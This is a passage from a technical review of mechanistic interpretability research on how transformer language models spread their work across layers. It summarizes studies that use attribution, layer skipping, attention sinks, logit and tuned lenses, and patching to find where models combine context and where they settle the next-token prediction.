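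Leaving out the first token, the relevance was divided between other tokens and the remainder. Other tokens made up about 27 per cent of it up to layer 9, 51 per cent in layers 10 to 19, and about 49 per cent in the last nine layers. Their share therefore rose clearly from the early to the middle layers but hardly fell after that, although Tan and colleagues conclude that the model combines context most actively in its middle layers. The ratio of the first token's contribution to the sum of the other two parts grew from about 0.15 in the early layers to between 0.27 and 0.36 later on.

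The remainder also includes more than the last token's own share. By layer 10, the hidden state at the last position already contains context from earlier layers, which counts toward the remainder. Tan and colleagues also removed weak connections from their graphs. If they calculated the remainder after this step, it would include many small contributions from other tokens.

These figures come from 23 mistakes by one small model. Tan and colleagues chose these mistakes because attribution to the input tokens alone hadn't explained them, and they call the analysis exploratory. The relevance grew steadily across the layers in 13 cases, mostly in the early layers in seven, and mostly in the late layers in three.

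Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, studied both correct and incorrect predictions in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They used a form of integrated gradients with a zero baseline to credit each hidden state for its share of the change in the next token's logit. Every route from the input to the output passes through every layer, so the credits at each layer should add up to the same total. If the last position has 30 per cent of the credit after one layer and 60 per cent after a later one, 30 per cent of the total has moved there between the two layers.

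Windows of ten words moved along the text one word at a time, so that each word appeared once in every position. In early layers, the last two words had 30 to 40 per cent of the credit, compared with the 20 per cent they would have if all ten counted equally. Their share grew with depth in all four models, until the final word had nearly all the credit in the last layer. The first two words had more than 25 per cent in the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, and a smaller share in later layers.

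The last position's share, whose growth Rahimi and colleagues describe as a recency bias, has to reach 100 per cent in any decoder, because only the hidden state there can affect the prediction after the last layer. That hidden state also contains information about earlier words, so the rise mostly shows this information moving to the last position, and isn't evidence that deep layers give recent words more weight. The results were almost the same when the researchers scrambled the words (correlation above 0.99), which also suggests that the results depend little on what the text says.

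### Corrupting or freezing earlier tokens

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) changed the hidden states of all tokens before the current one, starting from a chosen layer. In one test, they replaced these states with noise of the same length, either random vectors or the original entries shuffled. In another, they froze the states, so that every later layer read the chosen layer's states.

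Freezing the earlier tokens' hidden states preserves their information, so it shows whether those tokens need any more processing. Noise removes that information and shows whether the current position still needs to read it.

All the models have 32 layers. The table shows how many of these had to run normally before a change no longer lowered performance:

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
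| Naming a country's capital | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | about 15 | about 20–25 |
| Adding and subtracting single digits | Llemma-7B | 16 | about 29 |
| Answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | Llama2-7B | about 20 | 25–27 |
| | Yi-6B | 25 | never fully harmless |
| | Mistral-7B | 30 | never fully harmless |
| Summarizing news articles | Llama2-7B | about 20 | never harmless |
| | Mistral-7B | nearly harmless in the top layers | never harmless |

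When the models named a capital, the earlier tokens were ready by about the middle of the network, but the last position kept taking information from them for another five to ten layers. A third test gave a similar result. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the hidden states for "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with those for "France". This changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" when done in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, but not in the last third.

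They conclude that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally. This best fits the results for capitals. For summaries, noise in late layers still caused damage, perhaps because each new word of a summary requires information from a different part of the article. Small errors can also add up over a long text, whereas a capital's name is usually one or two tokens long.

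The noise test may exaggerate how long the models need to read other tokens, because it also replaces the first token. Heads that normally use that token as an attention sink may then copy noise into the current position. Mamidanna and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the start-of-text token available.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tried skipping attention from a chosen layer on. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they started from. They suggest that every number matters so much that the model needs attention in all layers. But on the same problems, noise in the last three layers or so did no harm, even though it destroyed the information about the numbers available to those layers. The model must therefore have needed something else from attention there, such as what the heads copy from the current position. This result comes from only one model,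 Llemma-7B, which answers about half of the three-number problems correctly without any intervention.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *KVComm* (2025) removed or kept hidden states at different positions in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models answered multiple-choice questions. In later layers, the last token's hidden state mattered most.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, by skipping one layer at a time at earlier positions and measuring the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Attention outputs also became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network. However, when they skipped the same layers at every position, the predictions changed about as much as when they skipped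 earlier layers. So most layers in the second half do little to prepare earlier tokens for later ones to read, but they still matter for the current prediction. Disruption and deletion therefore give different results here, much as they do for layer 4 of the imaginary model. The main results come from only ten math problems.

### Removing and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, and also swapped neighbouring layers. They report that the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. The damage was greatest at the ends of the network. Removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one.

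The deletion test suggests that the first layer does most of the combining and the middle layers very little. Lad and colleagues instead think the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, converting each token into the form that the later layers use. It would then be like layer 1 of the imaginary model, which combines nothing but still causes damage when deleted. They go too far when they call the first layer a function of the current token alone, because its attention heads can read other tokens' embeddings.

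The middle layers' robustness is weak evidence that they don't combine information, because several layers may copy the same information or self-repair may hide the loss. Lad and colleagues also suggest that overlapping routes protect the prediction. One test would be to remove groups of layers that seem to do similar work. If the layers back each other up, removing a group should do more harm than the total harm from removing each layer alone.

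From these experiments and other evidence, Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages:

1. In detokenization, early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
2. In feature engineering, the model builds up more abstract properties of the text.
3. In prediction ensembling, starting around the middle, many neurons together promote plausible next tokens.
4. In residual sharpening, the last layers suppress unlikely tokens and information that is no longer needed.

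The first two stages involve combining information from separate tokens. Attention patterns are better evidence for detokenization than the damage from deleting the first layer. Heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. Lad and colleagues also found an early head in Pythia 2.8B that attends from the last fragment of a word such as "refurbishments" to its earlier fragments, most strongly to the first. The head didn't do this in random token sequences that form no word.

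To study feature engineering, researchers trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Since "bank" has the same embedding in both sentences, the difference must come from its context. But the probe shows only that this information is easiest to read in the middle layers. Attention may have brought it in earlier, and MLPs may then have made it easier to read.

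### Mix, compress and refine

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) divides the network into three phases. In roughly the first 20 per cent of the layers, attention spreads over many tokens and mixes them. From there to about 85 per cent of the depth, most heads attend to the first token, so they do little mixing and the hidden states become "compressed". In the last layers, attention focuses on specific positions and refines the prediction.

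They trace the middle phase to the first token's hidden state, which can grow to thousands of times its earlier length. To measure compression, they put the hidden states from all positions into a table, with one row per position, and calculate how much of the total squared length lies along each of several perpendicular directions. The entropy is low if one direction dominates. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The share p of the strongest direction then satisfies

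p ≥ (c + α)/(c + 1), with c = M/R

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first.

Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000, and 100 other tokens have vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to it and to each other. Then c = 1,000,000/100 = 10,000 and α = 0, so the strongest direction has at least 99.99 per cent of the squared length. The entropy is about 0.002 bits. Without the first token, it would be log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, the highest possible value for 100 vectors.

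Low entropy therefore doesn't show that the other tokens have lost any information or become more alike. In the experiments too, the length of the first token's vector accounted for nearly all of the compression, and the alignment term added little. Each block also normalizes each position's vector separately before applying attention, so the first vector's great length doesn't obscure the others.

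The evidence for the mechanism itself is strong. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the start-of-text token in Llama-3-8B, the token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others. The entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a strong attention sink fell from 85–100 per cent to zero. Some other models, such as Pythia 410M, build up the large vector in several steps, and preventing only one of those steps had a partial effect.

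But mixing continues in the middle phase, although the name "compress" might suggest that it stops. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as a sink if it gives the first token at least 30 per cent of its attention on average, so a sink can still give up to 70 per cent to other tokens. A head can also attend mainly to the first token at most positions and read something important from other tokens at a few. In experiments by Mamidanna and colleagues, five heads were enough to collect the numbers in a sum, and those heads are in layers 16 and 17 of 32, well inside the middle phase.

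The measure of mixing has a similar problem. It is the average entropy of the attention scores, which is high when a head spreads its attention widely. Entropy is zero both for a head that attends only to the previous token, which may copy a word fragment the model needs, and for a head that attends only to a sink, which copies almost nothing. The measure can therefore fall because attention is less widespread, even if precise copying has not declined.

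Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also use the phases to explain why middle layers give good representations of whole texts. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues compared layers on 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. For nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger decoders and found that performance peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the depth. They suggest that compression helps with these tasks by removing irrelevant information.

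Skean and colleagues' other results make this explanation doubtful. They found that middle layers also beat the last layer in BERT, which shows little compression, and in Mamba, a different type of network whose entropy stays fairly even across layers. So middle layers can be useful without strong compression. A simpler explanation is that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token, or a hidden one in BERT's case, which makes other information harder to read. A good test would be to prevent the first token's vector from growing and check whether the middle layers lose their advantage.

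Newer designs may not have such a clear middle phase. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the same three phases in a standard transformer trained for comparison. But it suggests that gated attention, which scales each head's output depending on the input, could filter information at every layer and make the sharp compression phase unnecessary.

### Distinct stages or a gradual shift

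The best evidence for distinct stages is the sudden growth of the first token's vector. In each model that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, this growth happens at the same layers whatever the prompt, and preventing it removes the sinks. The end of their middle phase is less clear. The other tokens' vectors begin to approach the first token's in size at 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, long before the last phase begins at 85 per cent. The strength of the sinks in the middle and late layers also varies with the prompt.

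Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found sudden jumps. On the questions about capitals, accuracy often stayed near chance if the change started before a certain layer, and was much higher if it started at that layer or later. Accuracy rose more steadily on the arithmetic problems. Accuracy can jump even if the effect of the layers builds up gradually. Suppose a correct answer's logit starts 8 below its strongest competitor's and gains 0.5 on it for every layer that runs normally. The answer is wrong up to layer 15, ties with the competitor at layer 16 and is correct from layer 17 on. Because all the questions about capitals have the same form, many of their answers may become correct at about the same layer.

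The layer at which accuracy jumped also ranged from 8 for Llama2-7B with frozen tokens to 25 for Yi-6B with shuffled entries. Different tests find the change from combining to later processing at different depths, though they should find similar depths if the network had a single boundary. Csordás and colleagues place the main transition near the middle of the network, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place transitions at 20 and 85 per cent of its depth. Differences between models may explain some of this variation, but the studies also measure different things.

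Lad and colleagues describe their boundaries as approximate, noting that several stages can occur in the same layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. Swapping neighbouring middle layers in their experiments did only limited damage, which also fits a gradual shift.

Layers still do their work in a rough order. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between the layers of two Qwen models with different depths, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread a similar sequence of computations over more layers. This supports comparing models by percentage of depth, but computations can follow a stable order without clear boundaries between stages. Stages are therefore a useful description of what layers mostly do, and the sharp change in the first token shouldn't count as evidence that all combining changes at the same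 depth.

### Why both early and middle layers can be right

Studies of words split into several tokens find most of the combining in early layers. Busigin and Pinter, for example, found that corrupting the middle fragments of longer words did the most harm at layer 3. Studies of facts, arithmetic and examples in prompts find much of the combining in middle layers. Distance explains part of the difference, because a word's fragments are next to each other, while combining a name with a question often requires information from tokens further back in the text.

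*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much Llama 3.2-1B's hidden states at a given position vary across 262,144 texts. The variation grew with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers it levelled off after more tokens, which suggests that these layers take in context from further back. This evidence is indirect, because it doesn't trace information from any particular token, and it comes from one small model.

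Rahimi and colleagues found that content words such as nouns and verbs kept more influence at the beginning of the window, while function words such as "the" and "of" mattered more near the end. This also fits a difference in distance, since function words often depend on their immediate neighbours. But ten-word windows can't show how a model combines information across a page. Rahimi and colleagues found similar patterns with 50-word windows, though only in two texts and a scrambled version of one.

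Distance can't explain everything. In "42 + 20 + 15 =", all three numbers are within five tokens of the last position, yet Llama-3-8B can keep them at their own positions until layer 16 and still get the sum right. The kind of information being combined must matter too. The model has to rebuild a name that spans several tokens before using it, and the last position may first need information about what to retrieve, which would fit Geva and colleagues' finding that the relation arrives there before the name.

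The studies also examine different positions. Tan and colleagues measured what arrives at the last position in the prompt, while studies of split words look at each word's last fragment. In the Colosseum prompt, a profile of the last position would show when information about the name arrives there, but not the earlier combining of the name's fragments at position 5. The low share from other tokens in the early layers of Qwen3-0.6B therefore doesn't rule out a lot of combining at other positions in those layers.

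## Which layers settle the output

The last position can hold all the information needed for the prediction many layers before the prediction is final. The answer then becomes readable (a probe or lens can pick it out from the hidden state), becomes the top candidate, and reaches its final probability. These three events can happen at different layers.

Imagine a six-layer model that reads the Colosseum prompt and has only two candidates. The logit lens gives these values at "of":

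| After layer | Logit for "Rome" | Logit for "Paris" | Difference | Probability of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 88% |

Suppose the difference is −2 at every layer when the landmark is in some other city, because "Paris" is the more common word. After layer 3, "Paris" still leads, but a probe that has learned the usual difference can already detect that the landmark is in Rome. "Rome" takes the lead after layer 4 and keeps it. Layer 6 then lowers its probability from 95 per cent to its final value of 88 per cent. Someone who says that this model "has the answer" by a certain layer could mean layer 3, 4 or 6.

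*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) uses "saturation layer" for the layer after which the top candidate no longer changes, which is layer 4 here. Lower ranks can settle later. In the paper's example, the first-ranked token settles as "toy" at layer 44, the second as "ball" at layer 45 and the third as "ribbon" at layer 46.

The layer at which the output settles also varies a lot between tokens. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives examples from a 12-layer model. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" is the top candidate from layer 1 on. In another prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at layer 11, and in a prompt about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top candidate only at layer 12.

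### What the tuned lens adds

The logit lens dates from 2020. In symbols, it drops the later layers' outputs:

final logits = U · norm(h + later outputs)

logit lens = U · norm(h)

Here h is the hidden state and U the unembedding matrix. Belrose and colleagues point out that this amounts to replacing the later outputs with zero, which is an arbitrary choice. If later layers add roughly the same vector whatever the prompt, the model can come to depend on it, and the lens will misread any hidden state that lacks it. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned constant b, and it also multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A:

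tuned lens = U · norm(A·h + b)

Each layer has its own A and b. In a simplified example without normalization, the unembedding takes the logit for "Rome" from the first entry of a vector, but the middle layers store that information in the second. The logit lens then gives "Rome" a logit of 0 for the hidden state (0, 3), even though the information is present. If A swaps the two entries, the vector becomes (3, 0) and the logit becomes 3.

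In real models this change of form seems to be gradual. Belrose and colleagues found that a correction trained for one layer usually works nearly as well at neighbouring layers. For one prompt in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none. The logit lens can also be strongly biased towards certain words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. The same measure gave a difference of 0.0068 bits between the smallest and largest Pythia models in the comparison (160 million and 12 billion parameters).

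A and b are trained to match the model's own final output, not the next word in the text, so training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that are missing from the model. But the lens can still perform some of the later layers' computation, as long as that computation is linear. A close match at layer 10 therefore shows that the final output can be predicted from the hidden state, though the model itself may still need the remaining layers to produce it.

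*Darkness Visible* compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often the top candidate was the token that actually came next:

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The correction improves the reading at every layer before the last, but the tuned lens's accuracy still rises by 20 percentage points after layer 7. So a difference in form that a linear map can correct explains only part of the low accuracy in early layers.

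*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) uses the logit lens to conclude that GPT-2 forms the correct token roughly in its middle layers, and that later layers mostly raise that token's probability. This can't be true of most tokens in *Darkness Visible*, where even the tuned lens was right only 16.2 per cent of the time after layer 6.

The data in *Darkness Visible* also show that later layers can replace a correct candidate with a wrong one. With the tuned lens, the right token was the top candidate at some layer for 47 per cent of the tokens but at the last layer for only 39 per cent, so this happened for at least 8 per cent. Some of the correct candidates were probably lucky guesses, because readings at early layers consist largely of common words.

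Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to track predictions across the layers of four models of up to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top candidates were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80 per cent of these early candidates had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first make statistical guesses and then refine them.

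However, these guesses might come from the lens. A lens trained to match the final output will predict common words whenever the hidden state contains little information about that output. Gupta and colleagues tested for this by training a lens in which the most frequent token had a thousandth of its usual influence, and that token still dominated its predictions from early layers. This rules out the simplest kind of training bias, but it doesn't show that later layers use these guesses.

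The same problem affects their finding that words like "the" and "of" first become the top candidate around layer 5, while nouns and verbs do so closer to layer 20. If a lens outputs "the" by default, it will match the final prediction at an early layer whenever that prediction is "the", even if the model has not yet used anything in the prompt to arrive at it.

### From the current token to the next

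The hidden state at each position starts as the embedding of the current token and must predict the next one by the final layer. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where this shift happens in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They applied the logit lens to 1,000 Wikipedia sequences and checked whether the current or the next token was among the top five candidates. The next token overtook the current one around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift at other depths.

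One example contains the words "musical chord into". At "chord", the logit lens returned "chord" or "chords" up to layer 10, "itself" from layer 11 to 17, and "into" from layer 18 on. At "musical", it returned "musical" until layer 20 and then "instrument", which was plausible but not the next word. At some other positions, the middle layers produced only fragments such as "lenker". The middle layers may still represent the current or next token at these positions, but in a form that the logit lens doesn't decode correctly.

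Lys and colleagues think the residual connection causes a problem because it keeps adding the current token to a vector that should predict the next one. They trained small models that multiply the incoming stream by a factor below one, either at a single preset layer or where the model learns to do so. The learned version improved on the standard model by at most 0.8 points on four benchmarks. This only weakly supports their explanation, because the factor shrinks everything in the stream, including information from the context. When they tried each layer separately, only the first consistently helped, although the shift to the next token happens much later.

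The next token is often only a fragment of a word, so the model also has to turn its representation of a whole word back into tokens, which is sometimes called retokenization. Researchers have found late neurons that seem to do this. One neuron in a model's last layer responds to "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps to write "stragglers". Another responds to "n" and promotes "app", as in "nappies". These neurons continue a word that has already begun, but the model needs a similar conversion to choose a word's first token. The evidence is preliminary because it comes mostly from the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, and a neuron may do something else when it is less active.

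Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token answer takes the most layers to settle. When Pythia-6.9B correctly answered a factual question with a three-token name, the first token became the top candidate around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", for example, "City" is easy to predict. Single-token answers appeared around layer 15, much earlier than the first token of a longer answer. They suggest that the first token of a longer answer takes more layers because the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. Retokenization could also explain the delay, as could a difference in difficulty, since the short and long answers belong to different questions.

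### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues found that from around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors that whole layers add are shorter relative to the residual stream, as are the attention outputs mentioned earlier. The ratio rises again in the last few layers. It is low partly because the stream has grown, so a late layer has to add a longer vector than an early one to change the stream's direction by the same amount.

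They also calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream. A positive value means the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, a negative value means it removes some of that content, and a value near zero means it writes something new. After the earliest layers, the values were mostly negative until around the middle, where they turned positive and stayed positive. This measure can miss new information, because a layer that strengthens the stream and also adds something new still gets a positive value.

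The better evidence comes from skipping layers. Let Δ(l) be what layer l normally adds, and Δ′(l) what it adds when the model skips an earlier layer s. The effect of layer s on layer l is then

effect(s, l) = ‖Δ(l) − Δ′(l)‖ / ‖Δ(l)‖

Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added, although the current prediction depends on these layers. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction mostly without building on each other's results. Logit lens predictions also began to agree with the final output about halfway through the model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities of the next token.

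The logit lens is weaker evidence for this argument than the layer skipping. The lens would show the same rise in agreement if the answer were already present halfway up and the remaining layers only converted it into the form that the unembedding reads. Agreement on the top five candidates was also still rising in the second half, so the model was still changing which tokens it ranked highest. The word "refining" may wrongly suggest that the answer no longer changes at that stage.

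*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also finds that most layers don't assemble new features from earlier ones. One alternative it describes is ensemble averaging, in which many similar layers each make an imperfect correction and their errors partly cancel out. Extra layers then make the prediction more accurate without making the computation more complex. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similarly uneven use of depth in protein models, including some that don't predict the next token, so next-token prediction is probably not the only cause.

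### Effective depth

Researchers call the number of layers that do substantial work a model's effective depth. There is no agreed way to measure it. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used three measures on Qwen2.5 models:

- the layer where the cosine between layer outputs and the stream turns positive
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum
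- the layer where the lens and the final output first share more than 30 per cent of their top five tokens

The table shows each result as a percentage of the model's layers, on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K:

| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
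| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the cosine measure, the share of effective layers is about the same in small and large models, so Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models also have more ineffective layers. They found that the share is no higher in models trained to reason at length, which suggests that such models do better because they write more tokens, each of which gets another pass through the network.

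But the choice of measure makes a bigger difference than the size of the model. In the 7B model, the cosine measure classes a quarter of the layers as ineffective, while the top-five overlap classes only 4 per cent that way. A 30 per cent overlap is also a lenient threshold, since it means sharing only one or two tokens out of five. If the larger models reach it only near the final layer, their last layers must either change the leading candidates or convert them into a readable form. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two lens-based measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the KL measure put the effective depth at 7 per cent on GSM8K and at 75 and 89 per cent on two other tasks.

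### Harder problems

If a model builds up an answer step by step, harder problems should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e(l) on later tokens:

depth score = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

In a three-layer model with effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score would be (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.3) + (3 × 0.2) = 1.7. In Llama 3.1 70B, the score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions, with 20 examples tested at each level. Hu and colleagues also found no clear difference between easy and hard tasks.

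Curth, Lawrence and colleagues partly disagree in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They used short stories about families, each ending in an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model has to complete with "daughter". The task gets harder as the number of relationships in the chain increases from two to ten. Every answer is a single token, so the model has to compute it in one pass, and the measurement isn't an average over many easy tokens.

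In every model, the logit lens gave words for relatives a very high probability from about two thirds of the way up the layers. This shows that the models could predict the kind of word needed, which is easier than predicting the correct word. In the larger models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did badly on the task.

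Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and patched hidden states between the two versions. In longer stories, information about the changed word generally began to spread to later positions at earlier layers, so the models used more layers to combine the relationships. The score that Csordás and colleagues used measures effects on later tokens, so it could miss extra computation at the position where the model produces the answer. Both results could be correct, although the two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models.

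Training can change how much depth a model uses. When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, accuracy on harder stories rose at later layers, and the models spent many more layers combining information. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training, while models with only their attention blocks trained kept that ability and coped with the longer chains. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models had no spare layers for the extra steps.

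### Do late layers decide the answer?

An early layer can determine the answer even when direct logit attribution shows that late layers contribute most to its logit. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies the landmark's city to the last position, which adds 1 to that city's logit, and an MLP in layer 6 reads the copied vector and adds 5 more. In the Colosseum prompt, layer 6 then supplies five sixths of the logit for "Rome". If we replace the head's output with its output from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, layer 6 adds 5 to "Paris" instead, so the transfer in layer 3 determines which city has the higher logit. Layer 6 may still be necessary, because the head's contribution of 1 might not raise the city's logit above those of other words.

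Several experiments described earlier fit this pattern. Busigin and Pinter replaced one attention output in layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, which changed how the model represented a split word near the end of the network. In the questions about capitals, replacing "Italy" with "France" changed the answer when it was done in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, but not in the last third. Llama-3-8B could solve sums without reading any numbers after layer 17 of 32.

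The model may still have computing to do after all the inputs have arrived. In the sums, the layers after 17 may well do the adding. The prompt already determines a model's output probabilities before layer 1, so "deciding" must mean something narrower, such as determining which of two specific answers the model gives when a researcher changes one vector.

Results on multiple-choice questions show why late layers can't be dismissed. Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options rose to the top ranks in about the first half of Pythia-6.9B. To check this without a lens, they copied the last position's hidden state from a review-sentiment prompt into a multiple-choice prompt at the same layer. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, but after a transition in the middle layers, it answered "positive" or "negative".

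By then, the hidden state had fixed the set of possible answers, but the lens results suggest that the model chose among them later. On the multiple-choice questions, the top candidate kept changing in the second half of the layers. If the logits of A and B are 9.0 and 8.9, a late layer that adds only 0.2 to B changes the answer. In its review of this research, *Write Back the Δ* (2026) makes the related point that layers which contribute less can still compute something useful.

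Late layers can also make an answer worse. In the family stories with ten relationships, the logit lens gave the right word up to 50 per cent of the time in the middle of Phi-4-Reasoning, but only 10 per cent at the last layer, where the top candidate was often a blank line like those on a form. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on. If so, the late layers changed how the model would begin its reply, and it might still have given the right relative a few tokens later. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar loss when models count the letters in a word. It applies the lens before each attention block and each MLP to find where the model suppresses the correct count.

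A lens can show when the top candidate changes, but the information behind the change may have been present earlier in a form the lens doesn't decode. Patching could test this on multiple-choice questions. A researcher could write two versions of a question that differ only in the order of the options, so that the correct letter is A in one and B in the other, then copy the last position's hidden state from one version into the other, one layer at a time. The earliest layer at which the answer reliably follows the patch would show when that position holds enough information to determine the choice, even if the lens still ranks another letter first.
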